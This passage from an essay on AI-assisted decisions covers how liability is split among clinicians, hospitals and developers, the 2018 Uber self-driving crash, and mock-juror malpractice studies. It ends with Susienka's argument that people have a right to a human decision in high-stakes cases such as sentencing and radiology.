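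If the appearance of choice is enough, a company could put one absurd option next to the right one and let its staff feel responsible for the result. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that regulators shouldn't accept them. When only one action is safe, it seems more honest to let the system take it and hold the people who built and installed the system responsible.

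### The decider, the organisation and the developer

Several people usually contribute to a decision made with AI, and they control different things:

| Who | What they control | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Person who decides | How carefully they examine the case | Missing what a careful check would have shown |
| Organisation that uses the system | Which system it buys, caseloads, training and monitoring | Leaving too little time, or failing to notice that the system has got worse |
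| Developer | Design, testing and what buyers learn about the errors | Defects, careless testing and hidden error rates |

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that medicine has traditionally held the clinician liable. This gives an injured patient an obvious person to sue and the clinician a reason to be careful. But a clinician can't retrain the model or hire more colleagues, and the people who can do these things have less reason to if the clinician bears the cost.

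A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 ended in much this way under criminal law. The software in a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. Elish notes that the car's own emergency braking, which was off while Uber's software was driving, would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down and may have been watching a television show. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). The driver apparently wasn't doing the job, but Uber had chosen to rely on a person to stay alert while a machine drove, which people are known to be bad at.

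Dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has would be fairer, and Utah's protection for Doctronic's named prescribers is a step towards that. But fault is hard to prove. If a model misses a tumour, the patient may have to show whether the developer tested it badly, the hospital ignored a warning or the radiologist rushed, and each can blame the other two. Sharing responsibility among more people also makes it easier for each to feel that someone else is responsible.

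People harmed by a decision made with AI can be compensated before anyone settles who was responsible. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Suppose a hospital group reads 100,000 scans a year with AI, and 50 errors cause harm averaging $200,000 each. A fund to cover that harm would cost $10 million a year, or $100 a scan. Patients would be paid without having to prove who was at fault. If the fee were the same for every system, though, developers would gain nothing by making theirs safer, so the fee should depend on each system's safety record. A payment also may not satisfy a family that wants someone to admit a mistake.

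### Malpractice when a doctor disagrees with the AI

Courts in malpractice cases usually have to decide whether a clinician provided the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors face more legal risk when they reject AI advice than when they follow it, even though the advice may depart from standard care.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had found what the radiologist missed, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* They were more lenient when they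 also learned the AI's error rates.

This leniency makes sense. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and an AI flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 who don't. About 84% of its warnings are false. A juror who hears only that the AI found the bleed may think the radiologist ignored an obvious warning, even though radiologists would be right to dismiss most of these warnings.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, compared a radiologist who looked at the brain scan once with one who looked twice. Both missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice (Penn State, *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The second look didn't help the patient, but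 malpractice is about how carefully a doctor acted, so it is reasonable to give credit for it. However, a second look takes time, and a case file may not show whether the doctor looked properly. According to AJMC (2026), the study can't be used to predict what happens in real cases, or whether a second look helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

In some legal systems, court-appointed experts rather than lay jurors determine liability in these cases, and they may be better at telling a sensible disagreement from a careless one. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a randomised trial, and the title of their paper, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gives the general conclusion.

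These results matter outside court because doctors may change their behaviour to avoid being sued. Grayson Baird, who worked on both American juror studies, warns that radiologists have too many incentives not to disagree with AI. Suppose a radiologist dismisses ten of the AI's warnings, nine of them correctly. The nine patients avoid unnecessary treatment and never hear about it, but the tenth sues. A radiologist who worries about being sued will accept more false alarms and be less useful as an independent check. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording every override and its outcome, so that a court can also see the correct ones.

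### Whether people are owed a human decision

Better rules about blame wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants a person to decide. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that something is missing even when the AI gets the decision right and there is nothing to blame anyone for.

Susienka's argument starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, Susienka thinks this respect requires a human decision-maker who understands what is at stake for that person and tells them the decision. An AI can't do this because it lacks self-awareness and doesn't share human vulnerability. Judges and doctors also have duties to particular defendants and patients, which they neglect if they leave the decision to software.

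Susienka extends this to citizens, who owe it to each other to take part in running their society. If software used their data to work out what they wanted and acted for them, they might stop feeling responsible for the result. Handing over serious decisions therefore also harms the people who hand them over.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones. A right to a person who can override the AI may not be enough, because that person will be under pressure to agree with it. Someone who only passes on the software's conclusion hasn't taken responsibility for it. Susienka's standard is therefore stricter than requiring a human to have the final say, and a doctor who rejects claims in batches would clearly fail it.

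Susienka also objects that an AI judges people by statistics about others like them. This objection, like Judith Simon's point about crime predictions, is a stronger argument for giving people a hearing than for preferring a human's prediction.

Susienka's main argument works well for a prison sentence. Suppose a judge and an AI would both give a burglar three years. The judge can hear the burglar out, explain the sentence and condemn the crime on behalf of the community. No test can show that three years is the right sentence, whereas a test can show that a diagnosis is right. Susienka adds that judges who apply a law to real people may come to doubt whether it is just. A defendant may still have good reason to prefer the AI, for example after a history of biased treatment by the courts, and Susienka wouldn't forbid that choice.

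The argument is less convincing for a brain scan. The patient either has a bleed or doesn't, and the radiologist who looks for it often never meets the patient. Another physician usually explains the result and discusses what to do. That physician can give the patient all the recognition Susienka describes, whether a radiologist or an AI read the scan.

Patients also have a claim to an accurate reading. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a brain bleed, the AI alone would miss 10, while a radiologist with the final say would miss 20. Ten more people then go untreated so that a human can make the decision, which the hospital would find hard to justify to them as respect for their dignity. A doctor's duty of care surely includes using the more reliable method, so the hospital has wronged these patients too.

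Susienka allows for this reply by accepting that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, as long as we recognise what we lose. Dignity then has to be weighed against other considerations, and patients who know the error rates could do much of that weighing themselves. But they can't settle all of it, because if nearly everyone chose the AI, radiologists would get less practice, and the human alternative might become worse or disappear.

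Accuracy matters in court too, because a judge who overestimates the risk that someone will reoffend may lock them up longer than necessary. As with bail, the judge could leave that estimate to software but still decide how much it should count and explain the sentence to the person serving it.
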